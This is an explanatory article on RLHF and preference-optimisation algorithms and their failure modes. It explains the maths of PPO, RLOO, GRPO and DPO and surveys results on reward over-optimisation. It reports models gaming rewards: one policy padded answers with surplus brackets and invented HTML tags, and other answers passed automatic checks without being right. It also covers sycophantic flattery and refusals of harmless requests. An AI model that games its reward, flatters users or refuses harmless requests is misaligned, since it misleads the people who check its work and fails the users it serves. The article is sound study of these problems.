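# Failure modes of preference optimisation and reinforcement-learning fine-tuning in language-model assistants

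## What do rejection sampling, PPO, RLOO, GRPO and DPO do to a language model?

Preference optimisation and reinforcement-learning fine-tuning are stages of training that turn a language model, which by itself only continues text, into an assistant that answers requests. In both, a person, a second model or a checking program rates whole answers, and an algorithm then makes the model more likely to produce answers like the highly rated ones. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes the classic method, which OpenAI used to create InstructGPT by tuning the language model GPT-3 on example answers and on human comparisons between answers. OpenAI trained ChatGPT in nearly the same way. The failure modes of such training are unwanted habits that it makes more common, such as padded answers, refusals of harmless requests and flattery.

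Five algorithms recur in the published recipes: rejection sampling, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) and direct preference optimisation (DPO). They share most of their parts and have nearly the same goal. They differ in which answers they train the model on and in how they handle the bad ones.

### From text predictor to assistant

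A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of these:

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_{t}\pi(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

Seen this way, the model is a probability distribution over answers. In reinforcement learning, a "policy" is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. In language-model fine-tuning, the policy is the model being trained.

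Pretraining fits the model's distribution to an enormous body of text. Meta trained Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion tokens, according to *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026), a mathematical tutorial. The resulting model contains a lot of knowledge but answers questions badly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on these methods, shows how two models responded to the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The pretrained Llama 3.1 405B gave George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and a treaty on plant varieties. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI built on Llama 3.1, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped.

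The first step from one to the other is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate example answers. Each example pairs a prompt with an answer that somebody thinks good, and training lowers the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}=-\sum_{t}\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. This is the pretraining loss again, with the prompt's own tokens left out of the sum so that the model learns to write answers and not questions. Developers also take much smaller steps than in pretraining, by a factor of ten to a hundred.

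SFT needs a good answer to copy and gives the model no example of what to avoid. A comparison provides both a good answer and a worse one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) points out that people often find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an expert one. Each comparison is stored as a preference pair, which consists of a prompt, a chosen answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$. In an example from Zeng and colleagues, a student asks how to reply to a professor's email about a late assignment. The chosen answer suggests a polite apology and drafts it. The rejected answer advises the student to plead a lack of time and adds that professors have to deal with it.

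### Turning comparisons into a score

A reward model is a model trained on preference pairs to give an answer a single score, $r(x,y)$. Usually it starts as a copy of the SFT model, to which developers add a small layer that reads the model's internal state at the last token and outputs one number. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, an old formula for paired comparisons:

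$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The left-hand side is the probability that a rater prefers the first answer. It is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% when the first answer leads by one point, and 88% when it leads by two. Zeng and colleagues show that for the equation to hold exactly, one must assume that each answer has a fixed worth, that the rater perceives this worth plus a random error drawn from a Gumbel distribution, and that the rater picks whichever answer then looks better. Under this assumption, disagreement between raters comes from random error rather than different tastes.

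To fit the scores, one makes the observed choices as probable as possible, which means lowering

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}}=-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big)$$

averaged over all pairs. Only the difference between two scores enters. Add five points to every answer to a given prompt and the loss stays the same, so a score means something beside other answers to the same prompt and, strictly, nothing beside answers to a different one.

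For some tasks, a program can replace the reward model. It compares the final number in a mathematical solution with the known result, or runs code against unit tests, and returns 1 or 0. This score is called a verifiable reward.

### The objective and its exact solution

With a score in hand, the obvious plan is to train the policy until its answers score as high as possible. Practice adds a brake. Developers freeze a copy of the model from before this stage, the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and charge the policy for moving away from it:

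$$\max_{\pi}\;\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big),\qquad \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

The objective is the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model. The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions agree, and it grows as the policy puts more probability on answers that the reference model would rarely give. β sets how heavily the objective penalises this divergence, so training with a smaller β optimises the reward more strongly. Rafailov and colleagues say the penalty is there to keep the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and to stop it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

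The problem has an exact solution, and DPO depends on it. Put both terms under one expectation and define

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\;e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\;e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities add up to one. A line of algebra then turns the objective into

$$\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*\big).$$

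The first term does not depend on the policy. The second is optimal when the divergence is zero, which happens only when $\pi=\pi^*$. The optimal policy is therefore the reference model with each answer's probability multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$, then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one.

A small example shows how much β affects the ideal policy. Suppose the reference model answers the student curtly nine times out of ten and politely once, and the scores are 0 for curt and 1 for polite. With those scores fixed, the ideal policy is polite 23% of the time at β = 1, 45% at β = 0.5, 86% at β = 0.25, and more than 99.9% at β = 0.1. An answer that has zero probability under the reference model stays at zero whatever its score, because the solution only reweights answers that the model could already produce.

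Computing $\pi^*$ directly is out of the question, since $Z(x)$ sums over every possible answer. With Llama 3's vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are about $10^{51}$ strings of just ten tokens. PPO, RLOO and GRPO work from samples instead and climb towards the optimum by updates of this form:

$$\Delta\theta\;\propto\;A(x,y)\;\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

The gradient on the right is the direction in which to move the parameters to make answer $y$ more likely. The factor $A$ is the advantage, which measures how much better the answer scored than some baseline. The update makes the answer more likely if $A$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. Without a baseline, if all rewards were between 7 and 9, training would push up the probability of every sampled answer, and the useful signal would be in the small differences between these large pushes. Subtracting a baseline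 that does not depend on the answer being scored removes much of the resulting noise without changing the average update. PPO, RLOO and GRPO differ largely in how they obtain this baseline.

### Rejection sampling

Rejection sampling gets by without any of this. The current model writes several answers to each prompt, a reward model or a program scores them, and ordinary SFT follows on the winners:

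$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RS}}=-\log\pi_\theta(y_{\text{best}}\mid x),\qquad y_{\text{best}}=\arg\max_{i}\,r(x,y_i)$$

According to Lambert, rejection sampling typically generates 10 to 30 or more answers per prompt, with enough randomness that they differ. The prompts often come from the earlier SFT stage. When an operator returns the best answer to the user without training a model, the procedure is called best-of-N sampling.

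Rejection sampling can keep the top-scoring answer to each prompt, or pool the answers to all prompts and keep the highest scores overall. In Lambert's example, with five prompts and four answers each, selecting per prompt keeps one answer to every prompt, including a mediocre 0.6 for the fifth. Selecting from the pool keeps two answers to the third prompt and none to the fifth. Pooling compares scores across prompts, but nothing in a Bradley-Terry reward model's training puts those scores on a common scale.

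Developers can repeat the cycle, sampling from the improved model each time. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) test such a scheme, called RAFT, in *Back to Basics*. They note that its main advantage is its simple loss and its main drawback is that it leaves all but the best answers unused.

### PPO

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced PPO as a general reinforcement-learning algorithm, before it was used to train assistants. The paper's examples include a continuous control problem. When applied to language, PPO treats each token as a separate decision.

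1. The policy writes an answer to each prompt in a batch. The trainer stores the probabilities it gave to each token, under the name $\pi_{\text{old}}$.
2. The reward model scores each finished answer, and the score counts as a reward for the last token. Every token also pays its share of the KL penalty, $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$.
3. A value model, commonly another network of about the policy's size, predicts at each token how much reward is still to come. Comparing the predictions with what follows gives each token its own advantage $A_t$.
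4. The policy takes a few gradient steps on the batch, commonly one to four, and the value model learns to predict better. Then the trainer throws the answers away and samples new ones.

In step 3, suppose that halfway through an answer the value model predicts a final reward of 0.4, and the finished answer scores 1. Ignoring the KL penalty, the simplest estimate of the next token's advantage is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. The usual estimator, generalised advantage estimation, has a setting λ between 0 and 1. At λ = 1 it uses the actual outcome, as in this example. At lower values it relies more on the value model's later predictions, which makes the estimate less variable but introduces that model's errors.

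The formula for step 4 limits how far a single batch can move the policy:

$$J_{\text{PPO}}=\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\min\Big(\rho_t A_t,\;\operatorname{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\Big),\qquad \rho_t=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

The ratio $\rho_t$ is the token's current probability divided by its probability when it was sampled, and the clip function limits that ratio to between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$. Suppose $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and a token was sampled with a probability of 10%. If its advantage is positive, the objective rises until the probability reaches 12%, and raising it further on this batch gains nothing. If its advantage is negative, lowering the probability below 8% gains nothing. The minimum in the formula makes the limit one-sided, so if an update has moved a token's probability in the wrong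 direction, the gradient that corrects it remains.

PPO needs a lot of memory. Ahmadian and colleagues count up to four models loaded at once: the policy, the reference model, the value model and the reward model. They also found that clipping affected less than 5% of the loss per batch on average in their runs. A pretrained and fine-tuned policy changes slowly from one round to the next, whereas researchers designed PPO for control problems in which the policy starts out behaving randomly.

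### RLOO and GRPO

If the value model is needed only for a baseline, the baseline can instead come from comparing several of the language model's answers to the same prompt, which takes fewer computing resources.

RLOO does this in the plainest way. It treats the whole answer as one decision, samples $k$ answers, and measures each against the mean reward of the others:

$$A_i=R_i-\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j\neq i}R_j,\qquad R_i=r(x,y_i)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i\mid x)}$$

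The update then follows the general form above, with the same $A_i$ for every token of answer $i$. The baseline leaves out the answer's own reward, so it doesn't depend on that answer and doesn't bias the average update. The KL penalty is part of the reward. RLOO uses no value model, and the version that Ahmadian and colleagues brought to language-model training doesn't use clipping either.

GRPO comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report by the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek on a model for mathematics. It also samples a group of $G$ answers, but it subtracts the mean of the whole group and divides by the group's standard deviation:

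$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

These advantages go into PPO's clipped formula, with the KL penalty as a separate term:

$$J_{\text{GRPO}}=\operatorname{mean}\left(\frac{J_1}{|y_1|},\dots,\frac{J_G}{|y_G|}\right),\qquad J_i=\sum_{t}\Big\{\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\;\operatorname{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)A_i\big)-\beta\,\widehat{\mathrm{KL}}_{i,t}\Big\}$$

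Here $J_i$ adds up the terms for all the tokens of answer $i$, and $\widehat{\mathrm{KL}}_{i,t}$ estimates the divergence at a single token. This estimate equals $u-\log u-1$, where $u=\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta$, which is zero when the two models assign the token the same probability and positive otherwise. Dividing by the answer's length $|y_i|$ and dividing by the standard deviation can both affect how long a model's answers become.

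The group methods differ in how they treat a case like this one, in which a model writes four answers to a mathematics problem and a program scores them 1, 0, 0 and 0.

- Rejection sampling imitates the first answer and ignores the rest. In effect the weights are 1, 0, 0 and 0.
- RLOO compares the correct answer with three failures, so its advantage is 1 − 0 = 1. Each wrong answer faces a baseline of (1 + 0 + 0)/3 and gets −1/3.
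- GRPO subtracts the group mean of 0.25 and divides by the standard deviation, which is about 0.433. The correct answer gets about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58.

These numbers leave out the KL terms. Some software computes the standard deviation with $G-1$ in place of $G$, which changes GRPO's numbers to 1.5 and −0.5. In both RLOO and GRPO, the correct answer's advantage is three times as large as a wrong answer's and has the opposite sign. Lambert shows that, in general, GRPO without the division by the standard deviation gives RLOO's advantages multiplied by a constant, here 3/4. Dividing by the standard deviation then rescales the advantages by an amount that depends on the group. If two of the four answers had been correct, the advantages would have been ±2/3 in RLOO and ±1 in GRPO.

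If all four had been correct, or all four wrong, every advantage in both methods would have been zero and the model would have learned nothing from the prompt. Many developers therefore select problems before training, keeping those that the starting model solves in, say, 20% to 80% of attempts.

DeepSeek's original GRPO run sampled 64 answers per question, on about 144,000 questions, with β at 0.04. It raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems. The trainer updated the policy only once after each round of sampling, so $\rho$ was still 1 when it computed the gradient, and the clipping inherited from PPO had no effect. In that configuration GRPO is close to RLOO with rescaled advantages.

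### DPO

PPO, RLOO and GRPO all alternate between sampling and updating. DPO does neither sampling nor scoring during training. Rafailov and colleagues obtained it by running the exact solution backwards. Take the logarithm of the formula for $\pi^*$ and solve for the reward:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log w^*(x,y)+\beta\log Z(x),\qquad w^*(x,y)=\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Any reward function thus corresponds to an ideal policy, and one can read the reward off that policy by checking how much more probable it makes an answer than the reference model does. The awkward term is $Z(x)$, which nobody can compute. But the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and $Z(x)$ is the same in both. It cancels:

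$$P(y_c\succ y_r\mid x)=\sigma\big(\beta\log w^*(x,y_c)-\beta\log w^*(x,y_r)\big)$$

What remains is a formula for the raters' choices in which no reward model appears. Put the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, in the place of $\pi^*$, so that the ratio becomes $w_\theta=\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and fit it to the recorded choices exactly as one would fit a reward model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\log w_\theta(x,y_c)-\beta\log w_\theta(x,y_r)\big)$$

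In practice the trainer takes a stored preference pair, computes the probability of both answers under the policy and under the reference model, and adjusts the policy so that the chosen answer gains on the rejected one. The reference probabilities never change, so one can compute them once in advance. Write $\hat r$ for the implicit reward, that is, $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. A step that lowers the loss then moves the parameters along

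$$\beta\;\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_r)-\hat r(x,y_c)\big)\;\nabla_\theta\Big[\log\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)-\log\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)\Big].$$

The DPO gradient pushes the chosen answer's probability up and the rejected one's down. Each pair's gradient is scaled by a factor that is large when the policy's implicit rewards rank the pair wrongly and shrinks as the ranking becomes right. At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model, so both implicit rewards are zero and the factor is 1/2 for every pair.

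How quickly the factor shrinks depends on β. Suppose β is 0.1 and training has doubled the chosen answer's probability and halved the rejected one's. The implicit rewards now differ by only 0.14, and the factor has fallen from 0.50 to 0.47, so the push is almost as strong as before. For the policy to reproduce an 88% preference, the two log-ratios must differ by 20 when β is 0.1, but only by 2 when β is 1.

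DPO can train on the same four answers to the mathematics problem by pairing the correct one with each of the three wrong ones. Averaged over the pairs, its first update gives the correct answer a weight of β/2 and each wrong one −β/6, the same proportions as RLOO's 1 and −1/3. GRPO's first update points in the same direction if the answers are equally long. After that the methods diverge, because RLOO and GRPO sample new answers from the updated model while DPO keeps using the old pairs.

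The derivation assumes that the pairs came from the reference model, but developers often reuse public collections whose answers came from other models. When the original model is not available, Rafailov and colleagues recommend first fine-tuning the reference model on the chosen answers, which brings it closer to the distribution that produced the data.

### Three differences between the methods

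| Method | Does it learn from fresh samples? | Does it learn from bad answers? | Where does the judgement come from? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection sampling | Yes, once per round | No | Reward model or program |
| PPO | Yes, continually | Yes | Reward model or program |
| RLOO | Yes, continually | Yes | Reward model or program |
| GRPO | Yes, continually | Yes | Reward model or program |
| DPO | No, in its standard form | Yes, the rejected half of each pair | Labels on stored pairs |

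Training on fresh samples scores what the model does now. If the model starts using a new phrase halfway through a PPO run, the reward model will score answers that contain it. A fixed set of preference pairs contains only answers that some model wrote earlier. The distinction is not sharp, because online variants of DPO draw and label new pairs during training, and large reinforcement-learning systems often train on answers that are a few updates old.

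Rejection sampling is the only one of the five methods whose loss has no term that specifically lowers the probability of bad answers. A discarded answer can still lose probability, because training raises the probability of the selected answer and all probabilities must sum to one.

Developers choose the source of the judgement separately from the algorithm. *DeepSeekMath* used GRPO with a learned reward model, although many people associate GRPO with verifiable rewards. DPO relies on judgements made earlier, when a human rater or a language model labelled the pairs. In the popular public collections, most labels come from a strong language model that grades other models' answers.

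### What open recipes document

Developers seldom rely on one method. In Lambert's survey of published recipes, InstructGPT is the simple case: SFT on roughly 10,000 examples, a reward model trained on comparisons for 33,000 prompts, then PPO on 31,000 prompts. Tülu 3 (November 2024) used SFT on about a million mostly synthetic examples, then DPO, then PPO on about 10,000 prompts with verifiable rewards. DeepSeek R1 (January 2025) began with a short SFT stage, followed by a long run of reinforcement learning on checkable problems. Its developers then used rejection sampling from the resulting model to build a new SFT set of some 800,000 examples, and finished with more reinforcement learning, using rewards from both programs and reward models.

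Olmo 3, which the Allen Institute for AI released in November 2025 with its data and intermediate checkpoints, is the most fully documented reasoning model. Each pair in its preference data has a chosen answer from a large model, Qwen 3 32B, and a rejected answer from the much smaller Qwen 3 0.6B, on the theory that the contrast between the answers matters more than which models wrote them. Tülu 3 instead made sure that some answers came from the model being trained. The reinforcement-learning stage for the follow-up, Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, ran for almost four weeks on about 220 processors.

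Many recipes for training reasoning models also drop the KL penalty by setting β to zero. Their developers consider a program that checks answers harder to exploit than a reward model, and they want to let the policy move further from the reference model.

In 2026 several open models added a distillation step. Their developers start from a shared SFT model, train separate specialists for different domains with more SFT and extensive reinforcement learning, and then merge the skills into one final model. The merging is done by multi-teacher on-policy distillation, in which the final model writes its own answers and learns from the specialists' token probabilities. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has nine such specialists, and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra and DeepSeek V4 have more than ten each. GLM-5 puts three stages of reinforcement learning before the distillation. When a final model learns from specialists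 in this way, part of the rewards' effect on it is indirect.

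## Why can training for a higher reward spread a behaviour nobody wanted?

In their standard forms, PPO, RLOO, GRPO and DPO all aim at the ideal policy that reweights the reference model's answers by $\exp(r/\beta)$. The score $r$ is given to the whole answer. Suppose answers that open with a compliment score slightly higher than the rest, for whatever reason. Training then makes those answers, and therefore compliments, more common, even if nobody meant to reward compliments.

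### How far a habit spreads

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give an exact formula for the size of this effect. Their subject is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief, but the formula holds for any trait that one can measure in an answer. Let $g(x,y)$ equal 1 if answer $y$ shows the habit and 0 if it does not. The change in the habit's rate on prompt $x$ is

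$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*}[g]-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}[g]=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big(g,\;e^{r/\beta}\big)}{Z(x)}$$

The covariance is taken over the reference model's answers. It is positive when answers with the habit tend to have larger weights $e^{r/\beta}$ than answers without it, and negative when they tend to have smaller ones. The normaliser from the ideal solution, $Z(x)$, equals the average weight. Shapira and colleagues use β for the inverse of the β used here, so a larger β in their paper means stronger optimisation.

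To prove this, let $w = e^{r/\beta}$. The habit's rate under the ideal policy is $\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[gw]/\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[w]$. Subtracting the old rate, $\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[g]$, gives $(\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[gw]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[g]\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[w])/\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[w]$, whose numerator is the covariance of $g$ and $w$ under the reference policy.

For a yes-or-no habit with starting rate $p$, the formula simplifies to

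$$\text{change in rate}=\frac{p\,(1-p)\,(m_1-m_0)}{Z(x)},$$

where $m_1$ is the average weight among answers with the habit and $m_0$ the average among answers without it.

If a habit appears in 20% of answers and adds a fixed amount δ to the score, and nothing else affects the score, the ideal policy multiplies the odds of the habit by $e^{\delta/\beta}$. When δ/β is 1, the odds rise from 1 to 4 (0.25) to 0.68, and the rate rises from 20% to about 40%. When δ/β is 2, the rate reaches about 65%.

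Best-of-N sampling has its own version of the formula:

$$\text{change in rate}=N\,\operatorname{Cov}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big(g,\;U(y)^{N-1}\big)$$

Here $U(y)$ is the share of the reference model's answers that score no higher than $y$, so $U(y)^{N-1}$ is the chance that none of $N-1$ other samples outscores $y$. In the extreme case, every answer with the habit outscores every answer without it. Best-of-N then returns a habit-free answer only when none of the $N$ samples has the habit, which happens with probability $0.8^N$. The habit's rate rises from 20% to 59% at best-of-4 and to 97% at best-of-16. Only the ranking matters, so a consistent lead of a hundredth of a point has the same effect as a lead of ten points. Rejection sampling fine-tunes the model on the selected answers, which pushes it towards the same rates.

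### What follows from the formula

The factor $p(1-p)$ is zero when the reference model never shows the habit, so the habit cannot grow. The factor is also small when the habit is rare, at about 0.01 for a rate of 1%, compared with 0.16 for a rate of 20%.

A small bias in the reward has a larger effect as β falls. Suppose the habit adds 0.1 to an answer's reward. Under the Bradley-Terry model, raters would then choose the answer with the habit 52.5% of the time, which would be hard to notice in the preference data. If 20% of answers show the habit before training, the ideal policy shows it in 22% of answers at β = 1, 40% at β = 0.1, 65% at β = 0.05 and 97% at β = 0.02.

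A behaviour can also spread without causing the higher score. If raters reward information and informative answers tend to be long, longer answers will tend to score higher, and training will make answers longer too.

When optimisation is weak, the change is approximately $\operatorname{Cov}(g,r)/\beta$, and its direction depends only on whether answers with the habit score higher on average than answers without it. Under strong optimisation, a few very high scores can dominate the average weight. For example, answers without the habit might all score 0, while 99% of the answers with it score −1 and the remaining 1% score 5. Answers with the habit then score almost a point lower on average. Starting again from 20%, the habit's rate falls to 15% at β = 2, but rises to 32% at β = 1 and 98% at β = 0.5. A developer who checked only average scores, or only a run with weak optimisation, would expect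 the habit to fade.

### Where real training departs from the ideal

Shapira and colleagues assume a reward model fitted to unlimited data and a policy that reaches the exact optimum. In practice, training stops early and models have limited capacity, and real runs depart from these assumptions in two other ways that matter for unwanted behaviour.

First, during reinforcement learning a model learns only from answers that it samples. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) tested this with small language models trained from scratch on puzzle games. In the games a key usually opens a chest, but sometimes the lock has changed and only a hammer works. After two failures with the key, the best move is to switch to the hammer. The researchers controlled how often the training games showed that switch, then applied a variant of GRPO, a reinforcement-learning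 method. When the switch appeared in at most 1 of 232 relevant decisions, none of 90 runs learned it, and reinforcement learning reduced the already small probability of switching by between a quarter and a half.

Whether a run learned the switch depended on the number of groups in which at least one attempt switched and won. Half of the runs learned it when about 35 such groups were expected over a run, and nine in ten did when about 80 were expected. With four or eight times the original budget, 15 of 20 runs learned the switch that had earlier seemed out of reach. This mechanism doesn't require the behaviour to be good, so a long run could presumably pick up a rare exploit that a short run misses.

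Second, the ideal solution treats every prompt separately, but a real model uses the same parameters for all of them, so a habit learned on one kind of prompt can spread to another where it was absent. In one puzzle run, the model never tried the hammer on one obstacle during training, yet the probability of switching there rose by 93 percentage points because the model had learned the general rule from other obstacles.

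*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) measures this spillover for reward hacking, meaning answers that pass an automatic check without being right. As the researchers varied one setting of their experiment, hacks rose from 5% to 100% of the shared policy's accepted answers. A policy that could treat each prompt separately had a lower hacking rate than the starting model at every setting. At the favourable end of the range, sharing one policy across prompts suppressed hacking.

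### Goodhart's law and over-optimisation

In work on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. The popular version, known as Goodhart's law, is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." A reward model's score is a measure that training turns into a target.

The usual result is over-optimisation, in which the answers first get better and then get worse as training raises the measured reward. Lambert's *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation* distinguishes this from overfitting. An overfitted model has memorised its training examples, so it does well on them and badly on new examples of the same task. An over-optimised policy earns more reward on new prompts too, but the reward no longer tracks what users want. Testing on held-out prompts therefore exposes overfitting,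 but it misses over-optimisation if the same reward model does the scoring.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements were too expensive to collect at every stage, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, which the researchers used to train smaller proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised against a proxy, using best-of-N or PPO, and scored the results with the gold model.

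The proxy's score kept rising while the gold score rose, flattened and, in many runs, fell. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and $a$ and $b$ for constants that depend on the proxy and the method, the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{PPO}}=d\,(a-b\log d).$$

The best-of-N curve peaks at $d=a/2b$ and returns to its starting level at $d=a/b$. Gao and colleagues chose this form from data up to N = 1,000 and then confirmed it at N = 60,000. Larger proxies gave higher peaks and gentler declines. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance. Increasing the policy from 1.2 to 6 billion parameters barely changed the KL divergence at which the gold score peaked.

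Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to extremal Goodhart. Training moves the policy towards answers unlike those the proxy was trained on, and the link between the proxy and the true score is weaker there. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training pairs, the proxy will keep rewarding length past the point where it helps. Random error in the proxy would not by itself explain why the gold score falls instead of levelling off. If the proxy equals the true score plus independent, normally distributed noise of the same variance, half of every gain in the proxy is noise and the other half is a gain in the true score, so the true score keeps rising. Gao and colleagues call this regressional Goodhart, a term from an earlier taxonomy.

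Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, observed this weakening directly. They separated answers from their training runs in which the reward model's training data would support every token from those in which it would not. The proxy and the gold model ranked pairs of supported answers the same way 75.9% of the time. On the other answers, agreement fell to 58.1%, not far above the 50% expected by chance, and these answers became more common as training went on.

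In the same year as Gao's experiments, Anthropic studied the problem with human preference data in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). The researchers split their comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half, called the train model and the test model. They optimised policies against the train model and scored them with both. The two models' scores agreed closely up to about 150,000 training samples. After that, the train model scored the policy higher than the test model did, and the gap was smaller for larger reward models.

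This design detects errors that one reward model learned from its own half of the data, which are the part of over-optimisation closest to overfitting. It cannot detect a preference that both halves share, and the researchers acknowledged that two models trained on labels from the same raters may fail in the same way. Gao's experiments have a similar limitation because they treat the gold model as correct by definition. Neither design measures how far the labels depart from what people want.

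### What the general remedies buy

The standard defence is the KL penalty. In the formula, a larger β brings all the weights closer together and so shrinks the change in a habit's rate. But if responses with the habit consistently receive higher reward, the covariance stays positive at every β, so the penalty slows the spread without reversing it. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) likewise argues that the penalty limits the damage a flawed reward can do but doesn't fix the flaw.

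It is less clear whether the penalty achieves more than stopping early. In Gao's PPO runs it did not, because the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, and a penalised run reached the same score as a shorter unpenalised run that had moved equally far. Gao and colleagues warned that this result could be sensitive to the training settings, and newer experiments suggest that it was. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 models with several kinds of reward. The first column of results below gives win rates against reference answers to general instructions, with early stopping in every run. The other columns give accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics problems.

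| Training | Reward model, 3B policy | Program, 0.5B policy | Language-model judge, 0.5B policy | Language-model judge, 1.5B policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 26.3% | 3.0% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No regularisation | 44.2% | 52.1% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 52.8% | 44.2% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularisation | 59.2% | 56.2% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

With a learned reward model, the penalty added almost nine points on top of early stopping. With a language model as judge, the 1.5B run was useful only with the penalty. Without it, the policy learned to raise its score by adding surplus brackets and invented HTML tags, and its accuracy collapsed. When a program checked the answers, the penalty lowered the 0.5B policy's result by eight points and made almost no difference to the 1.5B policy. These results fit the practice of keeping the penalty for learned rewards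 and dropping it for verifiable ones. The win rates should be read with some caution because GPT-4.1 Nano both supplied the training preferences and judged the comparisons.

A KL penalty can also preserve hacking that the reference model already does. When two answers earn the same reward, the optimal policy under the penalty produces them in the same proportion as the reference model. If a checker accepts both correct answers and hacks, the penalty therefore keeps the policy close to the reference model's mix of the two. In one setting of *Wrong the Same Way*, training without a penalty had reduced hacking, but raising the penalty coefficient β to 0.3 undid that reduction and lowered accuracy from 98% to 82%.

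Gradient regularisation, the best performer in the table, penalises large gradients during training. Ackermann and colleagues argue that exploits often lie where the reward is sharply peaked, so that a small change in the answer changes the score a lot, and that the method steers the policy towards flatter regions. They concede that it would not help where the reward is wrong but flat. A reward that generally favours long answers may well be an example.

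Developers cannot use the training reward to decide when to stop early, because it keeps rising. A second reward model helps only to the extent that its errors differ from the first one's. In constrained PPO, developers find by experiment the reward level beyond which quality declines, then hold the policy below it. Dai and colleagues tested this method alongside plain PPO, a KL penalty and two kinds of ensemble, using an 8-billion-parameter gold model to judge quality. The constraint kept the proxy's score near the threshold, but the gold score continued to change, so a fixed proxy score evidently does not guarantee stable quality.

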